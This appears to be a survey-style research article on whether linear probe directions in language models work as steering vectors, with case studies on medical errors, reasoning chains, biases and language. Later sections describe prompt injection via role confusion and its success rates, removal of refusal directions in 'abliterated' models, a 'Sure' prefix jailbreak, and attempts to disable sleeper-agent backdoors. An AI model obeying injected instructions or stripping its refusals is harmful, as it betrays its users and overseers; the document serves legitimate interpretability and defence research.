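$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The same matrix defines the so-called causal inner product, $\langle u, w \rangle = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} w$, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Adding $\bar\lambda$ to Llama 2's activation for "Long live the" changed the most probable next word from "king" to "queen", but hardly changed the preference for "king" over "King".

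*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles appear almost everywhere, even between things that shouldn't have them. This makes the angles weaker evidence for the theory, but it doesn't account for the change from "king" to "queen".

A probe's vector generally needs some conversion before it can be used for steering. Suppose we multiply the first number of every activation by ten and adjust the weights so that the model computes exactly what it did before. The first number of a steering vector must now be ten times larger to have the same effect, whereas the first number of a probe must be ten times smaller to give the same reading. Adding the probe's vector to the activation is therefore a different intervention after the rescaling, even though the model still computes the same thing. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis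 Needs a Group Action*, conclude that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Each of the conversions above gives the same intervention before and after the rescaling, but they usually give different answers from each other, because one uses the spread of the activations and the other the spread of the output vectors.

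In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) describe adding a probe to an activation as a "type mismatch". They propose dual steering, which adds the probe to the average of the words' output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities, and then finds the activation that produces the new average. They prove that, of all the activations with a given probe score, this one changes the model's next-word probabilities the least. In one example, a probe for third-person verbs was supposed to turn "maintain" into "maintains". Ordinary steering gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, which dual steering avoided.

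Ordinary steering did reach its target in that example, but with side effects. It was almost certain to succeed, because Park and colleagues assume a probe that matches the model's own output probabilities for the concept, and such a probe can't be at right angles to the gradient. The classifier in the worked example instead predicts a label that the experimenter gave the texts, as probes trained in a middle layer usually do.

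### The probe may read a correlate or a consequence

A probe often picks up something that accompanies the behaviour but doesn't cause it. For example, models get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe can predict errors by detecting hard questions. Pushing the activation towards "easy" doesn't change the question's difficulty, so it won't necessarily make the model's answer more accurate.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a 2.6-billion-parameter model would solve a logic problem, using activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. The probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the model's confidence in its own words. On a second set of questions, that confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as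 the probe did. The probe wasn't only tracking difficulty, because when the model had answered the same question both correctly and incorrectly, it scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time. But none of Kirin's attempts to steer the model towards better answers worked.

A difference in mean activations can also pick up features that only correlate with the behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a mean-difference direction that perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones. The direction had captured differences in how the prompts were built, and adding it to the activations made the model fabricate more.

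A probe can also detect a decision the model has already made. In an older version of Kirin's test, the probe read everything up to the line where the model states its final answer. An audit of 1,557 answers found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by then. A probe can succeed on such text by detecting the stated conclusion, and changing the trace it detects doesn't necessarily change the conclusion. Kirin compares this to moving the needle on a fuel gauge, which doesn't add fuel even though the gauge helps predict how a trip will end.

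### The push may not reach the output

Even a direction that represents the right thing can fail if the later layers barely respond to it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the first-order rule into factors that they can measure separately. They take the behaviour to be $q$, the total probability of next words that express a concept. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each word's score changes as each number in the activation rises. A push then changes $q$ by approximately

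$$\Delta q \approx \alpha\; \sigma(Jv)\; \sigma(r)\; \mathrm{Corr}(r, Jv)$$

where $r$ is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma$ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

The factor $\sigma(Jv)$, which Shafran and Geva call capacity, measures how much the push changes the scores of different words relative to each other. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the activation's dimensions. Probe directions had 38% more capacity than random ones, and mean differences had 90% more. When Shafran and Geva confined each probe to the 128 directions with the most capacity, its typical accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while its median steering score rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Ordinary probes evidently relied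 on parts of the activation that the later layers hardly use.

Responsiveness, $\sigma(r)$, equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the probability the concept already has. It is 0.5 when $q$ is 50%, about 0.1 when $q$ is 1%, and about 0.01 when $q$ is 0.01%. Steering therefore does little to raise the probability of words that the context makes very unlikely. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely.

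The correlation term, alignment, measures whether the scores that rise belong to the right words. It depends heavily on context. Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for promoting a concept in one context and applied it in another. Its alignment there was at most 40% of what the second context's own best direction achieved.

They then steered on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in which each factor was high or low. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it, so that the vector suppressed its own concept. This plausibly explains why Tan and colleagues saw steering have the opposite effect on many prompts. But Shafran and Geva mostly measured the next few words, and a behaviour such as sycophancy is harder to reduce to a list of words.

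Another pathway in the model may carry the same information. Suppose that two attention heads each detect harmful requests, with outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the model refuses if either output is high:

$$b = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

On a harmful request, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, so removing $x_1$ changes nothing because $x_2$ is still 1. On a harmless request both are 0, and raising $x_1$ to 1 makes the model refuse. Adding the direction can therefore cause a refusal even though removing it can't prevent one. Other tokens can also provide a second pathway. If an experimenter edits only the last token's activation, later layers can still recover the information from earlier tokens through attention.

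A push can also come too late to have much effect. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and measured how a push towards green would affect the next word. A push at the word "green", seven tokens earlier, had 3.2 times the first-order effect of a push at the last token. The last token had more than three times the capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green". A push can also come at too late a layer. If the model computes an answer in layer 12 and attention has passed it on to later tokens by layer 20, a probe at layer 25 may still read the answer perfectly from the original token, but an edit there changes only a copy that the model no longer uses.

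### Detecting, steering and silencing

Someone who finds a direction for an unwanted behaviour may want to use it for detection, steering and ablation. The worked example shows that each use can require a different direction. Before any intervention, the average of $b$ is 1.6 higher in the group with the trait.

| Direction | Accuracy as a detector | Change in $b$ from a push of length 1 | Gap in average $b$ after ablation |
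|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, $(1, -0.8)$ | 95% | 0 | 1.6 |
| Mean difference, $(1, 0)$ | 84% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gradient, $(0.8, 1)$ | 68% | 1.28 | 0 |

The direction that best detects the trait is the worst choice for the other two jobs. If a safety team ablated the classifier direction, every activation would score zero and the detector would stop flagging the trait, but the model would behave exactly as before. If the team ablated the gradient direction instead, $b$ would be zero on every text, but the detector would still identify the trait with 95% accuracy. Ablating the mean difference removes the gap between the groups but leaves the variation in $b$ that comes from $y$.

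In real models, when several pathways carry the same information, silencing a behaviour may require removing several directions at once, even though adding one of them is enough to produce it. Yao and colleagues also point out that a vector's length changes the effect of adding it but not of ablating it, which depends only on the line the vector lies on. They give the example of a well-known study of refusal that added a mean difference in one experiment and ablated it in another. Both interventions worked, and the researchers treated the results as evidence for a single refusal direction, but the two results are evidence for different claims.

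### What would show control?

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found an accurate probe whose direction had no causal effect, and it recommends always publishing intervention results alongside probe accuracy. Intervention results can also mislead, so they need several checks.

A direction that controls a behaviour should work in both signs, with more of the behaviour when we add the vector and less when we subtract it. To second order, the effect of a push is

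$$\alpha\, v \cdot \nabla b + \tfrac{1}{2} \alpha^2\, v^\top H v$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $b$. Reversing the sign of $\alpha$ reverses the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If adding and subtracting a vector both increase the behaviour, as happened with the mean difference in the Poser testbed, the second term is probably dominating. The push is then disturbing the model more than it is controlling the trait. Half the difference between the results at $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ cancels the second term. A one-sided result isn't always a failure, though. If a model already refuses every harmful request, there is no room for a vector to increase refusals.

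The effect should also be much larger than that of random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that adding and ablating directions for moral concepts had the expected effects in a 7-billion-parameter model. It also warns that, without a random-direction control, these could be generic effects of intervening on any stable direction.

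Random vectors are a weak control. If the output responds strongly to only about 1% of the dimensions, a random vector lies mostly in the other 99%, and almost any direction learned from real activations will affect the output more. A learned direction for something unrelated is a stricter control. To test a sycophancy vector, we could build a formality vector in the same way, scale it to the same length and check that it affects sycophancy less than the sycophancy vector does.

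*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a readable feature that had no real effect on the model's estimate of where a particle came from. Removing it changed the error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated control features that were active equally often. Replacing the whole activation with its average changed the output by 56.4 degrees, so the estimate depended on the activation as a whole.

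A vector can fail because of the form of the intervention or because of the method used to estimate it, a distinction Hewitt draws. *ChainSearch* (2026) includes a directly optimised vector to tell these two kinds of failure apart. If the optimised vector changes the behaviour where the probe and the mean difference fail, the fault lies in how those two directions were estimated. If it also fails, adding any single vector there may be the wrong approach, although the optimisation could have missed a vector that works.

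Adding a vector tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Ablation removes the direction's component from the model's activations to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Ablation needs the same random and unrelated controls, because removing an important component can damage the model in general. If the behaviour doesn't change, the direction may still normally contribute to it, since a second pathway may have taken over. If the component is normally far from zero, setting it to zero is a large change, so setting it to its average value can be better.

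Finally, the effect should hold on new prompts that differ from the training examples in topic, wording and format. If the vector works only because it captures something correlated with the behaviour, these changes are a good way to break the correlation.

### A handle on the behaviour

A direction could pass every one of these tests and still not be the variable that the model itself uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why using the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which ranks questions by the kind of evidence they require. For refusal, the three levels are:

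- Association: do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses? A probe can answer this.
- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? Steering and ablation can answer this for the prompts tested.
- Counterfactual: on a particular prompt where the model gave a harmful answer, would a certain change have made it refuse?

Evidence from one level can't by itself establish a claim at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method supports. They reached that figure partly by treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal, although many researchers use them loosely.

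Successful steering shows that changing the activation along $v$ changes the output. It is a much stronger claim that the model has a refusal variable and that $v$ is that variable. The vector might mix several concepts, or act through a mechanism that the model never uses without steering. For example, a vector near the last layer might simply raise the score of the word "Sorry". Adding it would make the model refuse, subtracting it would make refusal less likely, and both effects would be larger than those of random vectors. If refusals always begin with "Sorry", ablating that direction might even prevent them. But the vector would have nothing to do with how the model judges whether a request is harmful. One test is to ask the steered model to rate the harmfulness of the request, since a vector that changed the judgement should also change the rating.

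Joshi and colleagues place necessity at the counterfactual level, because it is a claim about what would have happened on a specific input. Such claims seem easier to test in language models than in people or economies, because an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the ablation. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. After an ablation at layer 10, for example, the attention heads in layer 12 may restore the lost information. Whether the ablated component counts as necessary can then depend on whether the experimenter lets those heads' outputs change or freezes them at their original values.

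Many different vectors can also serve as handles for the same behaviour. If $v_0$ is a direction that the later layers ignore, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the two vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same first-order effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that the behaviour alone can never single out one vector as the true representation. The algebra is correct for a single prompt. But $J$ changes with the prompt, and Shafran and Geva found that the directions with high capacity change as well, so a $v_0$ that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Testing on varied prompts should therefore rule out some of the alternatives.

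The experiments by Venkatesh and Kurapath are less convincing than the algebra. For each of five traits, they built one vector from a mean difference and another from the direction of greatest variance, and found that the two had nearly the same effect on the output. But for sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the two vectors pointed in substantially opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54). If two such vectors produce the same sentiment, the most likely explanation is that neither was applied strongly enough to change it much.

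Even someone who only wants to control a model's behaviour needs the steering vector to work on new prompts. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test set is evidence about other prompts only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test set and fail elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how well the tests cover the prompts the model will receive. Typical requests are enough to test a vector that makes a writing assistant more formal, but a vector meant to stop harmful answers also has to work against jailbreaks that nobody has written yet. If it only makes the model more likely to say "Sorry", it would probably fail against an attacker who makes the model begin its answer with "Sure".

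## What happened when predictive directions were used to steer?

Most experiments that steered along a direction chosen because it predicts a behaviour found little or no effect on that behaviour. Some of these null results are weaker evidence than others. An experiment can miss a real effect if the behaviour had no room to change, if there were too few prompts, or if the steering was too weak for any direction to have an effect.

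A positive control guards against the last problem. The experimenter steers the same model, with the same code, along a direction that should work and checks that it does. A random-direction control isn't enough, because if neither the probe direction nor the random direction changes the model's behaviour, the probe direction may be ineffective or the push may have been too small.

### Backdoors

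A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Someone could add one to an open-weight model and upload the result. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their name, which means someone has removed the refusal direction. Their weights already differ from the original model's, so a backdoor added at the same time would be hard to notice.

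In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had published for detecting sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger appears. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

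A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, which shows that steering could affect these backdoors and that the null result was at least partly due to the choice of direction. This is little help to someone who suspects a backdoor, because they don't know the trigger and, if they did, could filter it out of the input.

Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Steering might therefore seem to have removed a backdoor when it has only made the model worse at writing in general, including writing the backdoor's intended output.

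### Medical errors

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers some medical exam questions correctly on most attempts but not all. Its errors on these questions look like a good target for steering, because the model can evidently reach the right answer. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, sampled ten answers to each of 10,178 questions. Liu labelled a long wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got that question right at least six times out of ten. The label describes a pattern of results rather than a known cause. Answers with this label made up 31% of all wrong answers.

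A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing "other". It identified 34% of the overthinking cases. A probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers was more accurate, at 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on a separate test set of 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The configurations included mean differences, probe weights, steering at several layers, and combinations of up to five directions. The table shows some of the results, along with two other kinds of intervention.

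| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mean difference, matched to the type of error | −0.2 |
| The same at five layers | −1.6 |
| Probe for overthinking against correct answers | +1.5 |
| The same probe with a stronger push | −3.8 |
| Direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
| Ablation of the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Small trained network | +2.8 |

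Steering was strong enough to change many of the model's answers, but it didn't improve results. When Liu re-ran three of the conditions and kept the full text, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers. With the overthinking direction and the shared direction, it made at least two correct answers wrong for every error it fixed, and it shifted the model towards one answer letter. Steering also failed in nine configurations on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, and on 300 science and mathematics questions.

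The sample is large enough to rule out a big benefit but not a small one. For the matched mean difference, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points, and Liu estimates that each test had about a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. The 29 results near zero share a model, a set of questions and many similar directions, so they are much weaker evidence than 29 independent tests would be, although Liu argues that together they are decisive.

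The positive control is also weak. Steering along a refusal direction raised refusals on 50 borderline prompts from four to at most nine. Steering the opposite way had no effect, which is unsurprising with only four refusals to remove. The increase confirms that the code works, but it doesn't show that adding a fixed vector could ever correct several steps of reasoning. Liu knows of no established case where it does.

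The ablation result suggests that the direction plays some role in the model's answers. Removing it corrected 131 answers and spoiled 177. On a subset of 300 questions, removing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, whereas removing ten random directions, one at a time, changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average and −2.0 at worst. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with, or is part of, the computation the model needs for correct answers.

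Random directions are a lenient comparison, however. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so its component along a random direction is typically about one sixty-fourth of its length. The component along a mean-difference direction may be much larger, in which case ablating it is a bigger edit. In the abstract, Liu calls the method LEACE, which is the name of a more careful procedure for erasing a concept. According to a footnote, Liu used a simple projection and did not test the full procedure. A variant that partly corrects for ordinary variation in the activations lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

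The probe reads the last token of a finished answer. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, was only 54.4% accurate at detecting overthinking. The signal therefore arises mostly while the model is writing, which may be too late for a correction.

A predictive direction can still help decide which answers to trust. Liu trained another probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, and kept only the 60% of test answers with the highest probe scores. Accuracy on those was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points. A majority vote over ten answers gave 72.7% on the whole test set, but took ten times the compute.

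The small trained network did raise accuracy, correcting 140 wrong answers while making 104 right answers wrong. It used the same labels as the steering vectors but could move each activation differently. This hints that a more flexible intervention might work, though the gain is small and comes from one network on one model.

### Errors in a chain of reasoning

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether the reasoning a model writes before it answers affects the answer. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B-IT had solved correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The model ignored the error, openly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. It followed the error in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics and in 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

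Linear probes could partly predict whether the model would follow an error. In 78% of pairs, the best probe ranked a case where the model followed the error above one where it didn't. Jia and Mu then took the direction from a linear probe at layer 21 and added it to the model's activations at strengths from −10 to 10.

The experiment produced 11,556 continuations, including controls. When the model had originally ignored the error, steering did not change the outcome in any of 726 continuations. When the model had followed the error, it almost always still followed it after steering. Four random directions gave the same results. Cases where the model openly corrected the error were too few to support a conclusion.

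The large total makes this null result look stronger than it is. Since 726 is 11 times 66, the zero changes probably come from 66 texts, each steered at 11 strengths. Jia and Mu calculate that the true rate of change is at most 0.41%, but 66 independent texts would only support a limit of about 4%. That is still low, and the behaviour had plenty of room to change. A greater doubt is that the steering may have been too weak, since none of the single directions in this experiment changed the behaviour.

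Jia and Mu also steered along eight directions at once, taken from a probe for all three outcomes. This changed 14 of the 57 cases in which the model had followed the error (25%, confidence interval 15% to 37%), compared with at most 5% for any single direction. It was the best result from 66 combinations of directions and strengths, so it probably overstates the effect. But a second set of eight directions, built from a mean difference and the main axes of variation, worked less well, which suggests that the effect of the probe's directions did not come only from a larger disturbance.

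The most reliable outcome in this study is whether the model followed the error. Two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed on this every time, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 96% of cases. The line between ignoring an error and correcting it is much less clear. Among cases where the model did not follow the error, rewording the judge model's instructions changed the share counted as "ignored" from 4% to 89%.

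### Paper losses and settled losses

People tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled, a pattern economists call the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 4B represents this distinction, using pairs of prompts that described the same outcome as either open or settled. They computed a direction from the mean difference in layer 18 activations across 756 pairs. In another 756 pairs, the settled version had the higher projection onto this direction 91% of the time. The figure was 81% for the gambling and investment prompts that they later steered.

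Steering along this direction hardly affected the model's bets, which could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs when Walsh and Barkett pushed towards "settled", and by 12 francs when they pushed towards "open". If the direction controlled betting, bets should have risen when they pushed one way and fallen when they pushed the other.

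The push seems to have been large enough. At its strongest, it was at least about the size of the average gap between the open and settled versions of a gambling prompt. But Walsh and Barkett applied it at one layer and only to the last token, so the earlier tokens still carried the original description.

Walsh and Barkett's positive control had only a small effect. They asked the model to label each scenario as "realized" or "paper", and steering at a strength of 100 raised the share of "realized" labels from 14.0% to 19.8%. Steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. Without steering, the model's labels were right only 52% of the time, so it could hardly make the distinction in words. Some of these prompts also repeated the instructions by mistake. In the main test, about a quarter of the 648 prompts yielded no usable comparison, and Walsh and Barkett report no random-direction control.

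More basically, models may not have a realization effect to control. In separate tests on 25 models, settled losses led to larger bets, the opposite of the human pattern. Within Gemma's matched pairs, differences in projection were almost unrelated to differences in bets (correlation 0.07). If the model doesn't use the distinction when it bets, steering along even a perfect direction for that distinction wouldn't change the bets.

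This experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that Gemma can represent something about a scenario without using it in a decision, but poor evidence that risk-taking can't be steered. Kocielnik and colleagues did change models' gambling choices, using vectors built from the choices themselves.

### One bias, two related models

A probe direction can steer one model but fail to steer a closely related one. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 questions with tempting wrong answers, each based on a known human bias such as base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is). They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained to reason at length before answering.

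Liu and Sreedhar took a linear-probe direction from activations before the answer begins and added it while the model wrote its answer. On the three types of bias that affected the models most, Llama gave the tempting answer 31% of the time at a strength of +5 and 69% of the time at −5. The rate changed steadily in between, and none of the answers were incoherent. Steering with the probe direction clearly worked here, since reversing the sign reversed the effect.

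Steering R1-Distill at four layers produced only small, irregular changes. The rate of tempting answers varied by 5 points at layer 31, with no consistent trend, although the distinction was still linearly readable. The model remained highly vulnerable to some of the biases and gave the tempting answer to 25.5% of all questions, compared with 33.2% for Llama, so a floor effect does not explain the small changes.

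However, the push may have been too weak for R1-Distill, since a strength that worked in Llama is not necessarily sufficient in another model. In some additional tests on R1-Distill, steering hardly changed the model's predictions after the prompt, so there was little chance of detecting an effect in those tests. Liu and Sreedhar therefore limit their conclusion to fixed pushes of this size and leave open whether calibrated or changing ones would work.

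### Language

Steering worked most clearly for changing which language a model writes in. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) collected activations from thousands of sentences and their translations and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they varied. From the top 150, Srivastav chose the one that best separated the two languages. Choosing a direction by how well it separates two groups is similar to training a probe, though no probe was trained here.

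The table shows the share of Chinese characters in Qwen 3.5-2B's output. The random pushes were the same length as the pushes along the language direction.

| Push | Unsteered | Language direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | almost 0% | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| Chinese to English | 89.0% | 0.1% | 86.6% |

These results leave little doubt that the direction controls the output language, because the output had room to shift toward either language, random pushes had almost no effect, and counting characters measures the language without a judge model. Srivastav also changed the output language in six other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and with English–Spanish and Chinese–Spanish pairs.

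The best layers for steering differed between models and languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering into Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23 of 24, while steering into English worked across a much wider range of layers. Strong steering in late layers often made the text repetitive. With suitable settings, the steered answers kept their meaning and the model could still answer simple science questions, but each output in the main experiments was at most 40 tokens long.

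Language is probably an unusually easy property to steer. It shows in nearly every word, and these models can already write in both languages. Translated pairs also have the same content, so much of the difference between the two groups of activations comes from language. By contrast, correcting a medical error requires a different change for each question.

Random directions do not always have as little effect as they did here. In an October 2026 test on narrative events, a random direction shifted behaviour by 6.58 points, and the probe direction shifted it by 23.70 points more. The probe direction clearly had an effect of its own, but without the random control the test would have put that effect at about 30 points.

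### Who does the model think is speaking?

A chat model receives everything as one stream of text, with markers showing which parts come from the user, a tool or its own earlier reasoning. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material the model will process, such as a web page, and the model follows it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to detect which role a model assigns to a passage. They found that the activations for injected text resemble those for the trusted role it imitates. They argue that models infer who is speaking from the style of the text, and that this confusion causes the attacks to succeed.

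Mogford, who tests AI systems by attacking them, reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and then tried to test the cause with two versions of 16 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 75% of the versions that imitated the style of the model's own reasoning and 25% of those that had the same content in plainer language.

Steering along the probe's direction for "own reasoning" greatly changed the probe's reading but hardly changed compliance. When the reading was about 0.93 for both versions, the success rates were still 75% and 25%. A random vector changed neither the reading nor the behaviour. Mogford first concluded that the probe's direction predicted compliance without affecting it.

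Mogford withdrew this conclusion after a positive control, a direction built to change compliance, also barely worked. The direction was the difference between activations on attacks that had succeeded and attacks that the model had refused. Pushing plain requests towards "success" should have raised their success rate but lowered it from 25% to 19%, a change of one request out of 16. Pushing the imitations towards "refusal" lowered their success rate from 75% to 62%.

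That was the right decision, but the control could fail for the same reasons as the probe, because the difference between successes and refusals is also a predictive direction. A vector trained directly to change compliance would have better tested whether steering could have any effect in this set-up. The sample is also very small. Four successes out of 16 are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 50%.

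Mogford next tried activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. Putting the plain version's activations into the imitation's run cut the success rate from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size lowered it just as much, so the drop couldn't be attributed to the role. The theory remained untested, because steering had been too weak to test it either.

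charlescye, a LessWrong user who is one of the original paper's authors, agreed that probe directions are "downstream measurements of the internal role feature, not the upstream causal vector". The authors had seen good steering results at first but found that they weren't robust. Their causal claim rests on a different experiment, which kept an embedded command the same and changed only whether the surrounding text marked it as user input or tool output. The probe's reading and the model's compliance changed together. According to charlescye, any third factor that could explain both would have to be role perception or a part of it.

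This argument is plausible, but it depends on the assumption that the marking affects compliance only by changing the model's representation of who is speaking. The marking might also, for example, make the command stand out from the rest of the page, which could itself increase compliance.

A follow-up experiment used the same contrast to build a steering vector. The researchers recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations at layer 11 on a command marked as user input and on the same command marked as tool output, then subtracted one from the other. They ran the model as an agent that had to summarise a web page containing the command, and counted how often it obeyed it.

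Adding the vector to the version marked as tool output raised compliance from near 0 to near 80%, and compliance rose steadily with strength. Adding the reversed vector to the version marked as user input lowered compliance to nearly 0. With 50 attempts at each strength, effects this large can't be sampling noise, and they are good evidence that the difference between the two markings affects what the model does. They don't completely establish what the vector represents, because it would also include anything else the marking changed, such as how much the command stood out.

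The mean-difference and probe experiments also differed in the task, the layer, the number of trials and the contrast behind the vector (marking in one case, writing style in the other), so they don't establish that mean differences work here and probes don't. Five people had told the original authors that steering didn't work, but all of them had tested only the version with imitated reasoning. Steering along both directions in the web-page task would be a fairer comparison.

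### Testing a direction before using it

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a defence against prompt injection, shows how to select directions for control. Russinovich builds a direction from pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. This method resembles Mogford's failed positive control, but Russinovich keeps a direction only if it passes pre-specified tests of whether it changes the behaviour and leaves the model's other abilities intact. The defence then subtracts the direction from the activations at every token of a tool's output during prefill.

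Russinovich tested the defence on five open-weight models with 8 to 106 billion parameters. On attacks not used to build the directions, the success rate fell from 21–100%, depending on the model, to 0–17%. The models kept 93–100% of their performance on ordinary tasks, but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text.

In some attacks, however, the model makes a legitimate tool call but fills in a value that the attacker chose. The defence stopped only 13 of 18 such attacks. The decision to use the attacker's value became linearly readable while the model was writing the value, but not at the earlier points that Russinovich examined. Steering during prefill or decoding did not remove it. Russinovich suggests handling these attacks outside the model's activations, with controls that track where each value in a tool call came from.

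## What happens when a steered model holds a long conversation?

Over a long conversation, constant steering often keeps producing the intended behaviour while the text deteriorates. After 20 turns with an ordinary mean-difference vector, one model still mentioned the intended concept in half of its replies, but only 13% of the replies were fluent. Cleaner vectors, and methods that steer only some tokens, did much better in tests of 5 to 20 turns.

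### How a constant push builds up

Suppose that an experimenter adds a vector at layer 15 whenever the model writes an answer, and leaves the system prompt and the user's messages alone. The push then spreads through the conversation:

1. The model writes a token with the vector added, and the altered keys and values from the layers above 15 go into the KV cache.
2. The next token gets its own push at layer 15. In the layers above, it also attends to the stored entries and picks up part of the earlier push from them.
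3. The user's next message attends to the same entries, so its activations shift a little too, although nobody steered it.
4. When the model answers again, it reads its earlier steered answers as part of the conversation and tends to carry on in the same vein.

We call steps 1 to 3 the cache route and step 4 the text route. The text route would exist even if someone else had typed the steered answers. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, each earlier answer that shows the trait works like one more example in the prompt. Faults can spread the same way, since a model that has repeated a sentence tends to repeat it again.

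Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, warn that small pushes can compound across layers and tokens until the model is oversteered. There is probably a limit to this. Attention takes a weighted average of the tokens it reads, with weights that sum to 1, so a thousand steered tokens don't deliver a thousand pushes. As a simplification, suppose that each layer above the steered one adds $c$ times the average push among the tokens it attends to. Once all of those tokens carry the push, it grows by a factor of $1 + c$ per layer, and after $n$ layers it is

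$$\delta_n = (1 + c)^n\, \alpha v$$

With made-up values of $c = 0.05$ and $n = 20$, the push grows to 2.7 times its original size. At the start of the first answer, when nearly all the attention goes to unsteered tokens, it stays close to its original size. A fixed steering strength therefore acts like a larger one as steered text fills the context, up to a ceiling. A conversation would probably approach the ceiling within a few answers, so a decline that continues for 20 turns needs another cause, such as the text route.

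Re-encoding the transcript separates the effect of the cache from the effect of the steered text. The experimenter discards the cache and runs the whole conversation through the model again with steering off. The new cache entries come from unaltered activations, but the steered text is still there. If the experimenter instead steers every token during re-encoding, including the prompt, the model adds the vector to its old answers again and rebuilds the same cache, so re-encoding makes no difference.

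### Twenty turns with the same cache

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a test of steering in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. The researchers kept the model's cache throughout each conversation. They steered the model towards five concepts, such as islands and geographical locations, and held 30 conversations per method, using a fixed list of follow-up questions. They tuned each method on the first turn only. Their own method removes from the steering vector any directions along which other concepts vary more than the target concept does.

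The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

| Method | Shows the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Cleaned vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The steered model kept producing the concept but fell into repetition loops, while the prompted model stayed fluent but gradually dropped the concept. With the mean-difference vector, a third of the early replies already weren't fluent, so part of the later collapse may come from a poor vector or a poor choice of strength. The test is also lenient because the judge model stopped checking relevance after the first turn, so a fluent reply about islands that didn't address the user's question would count as a success.

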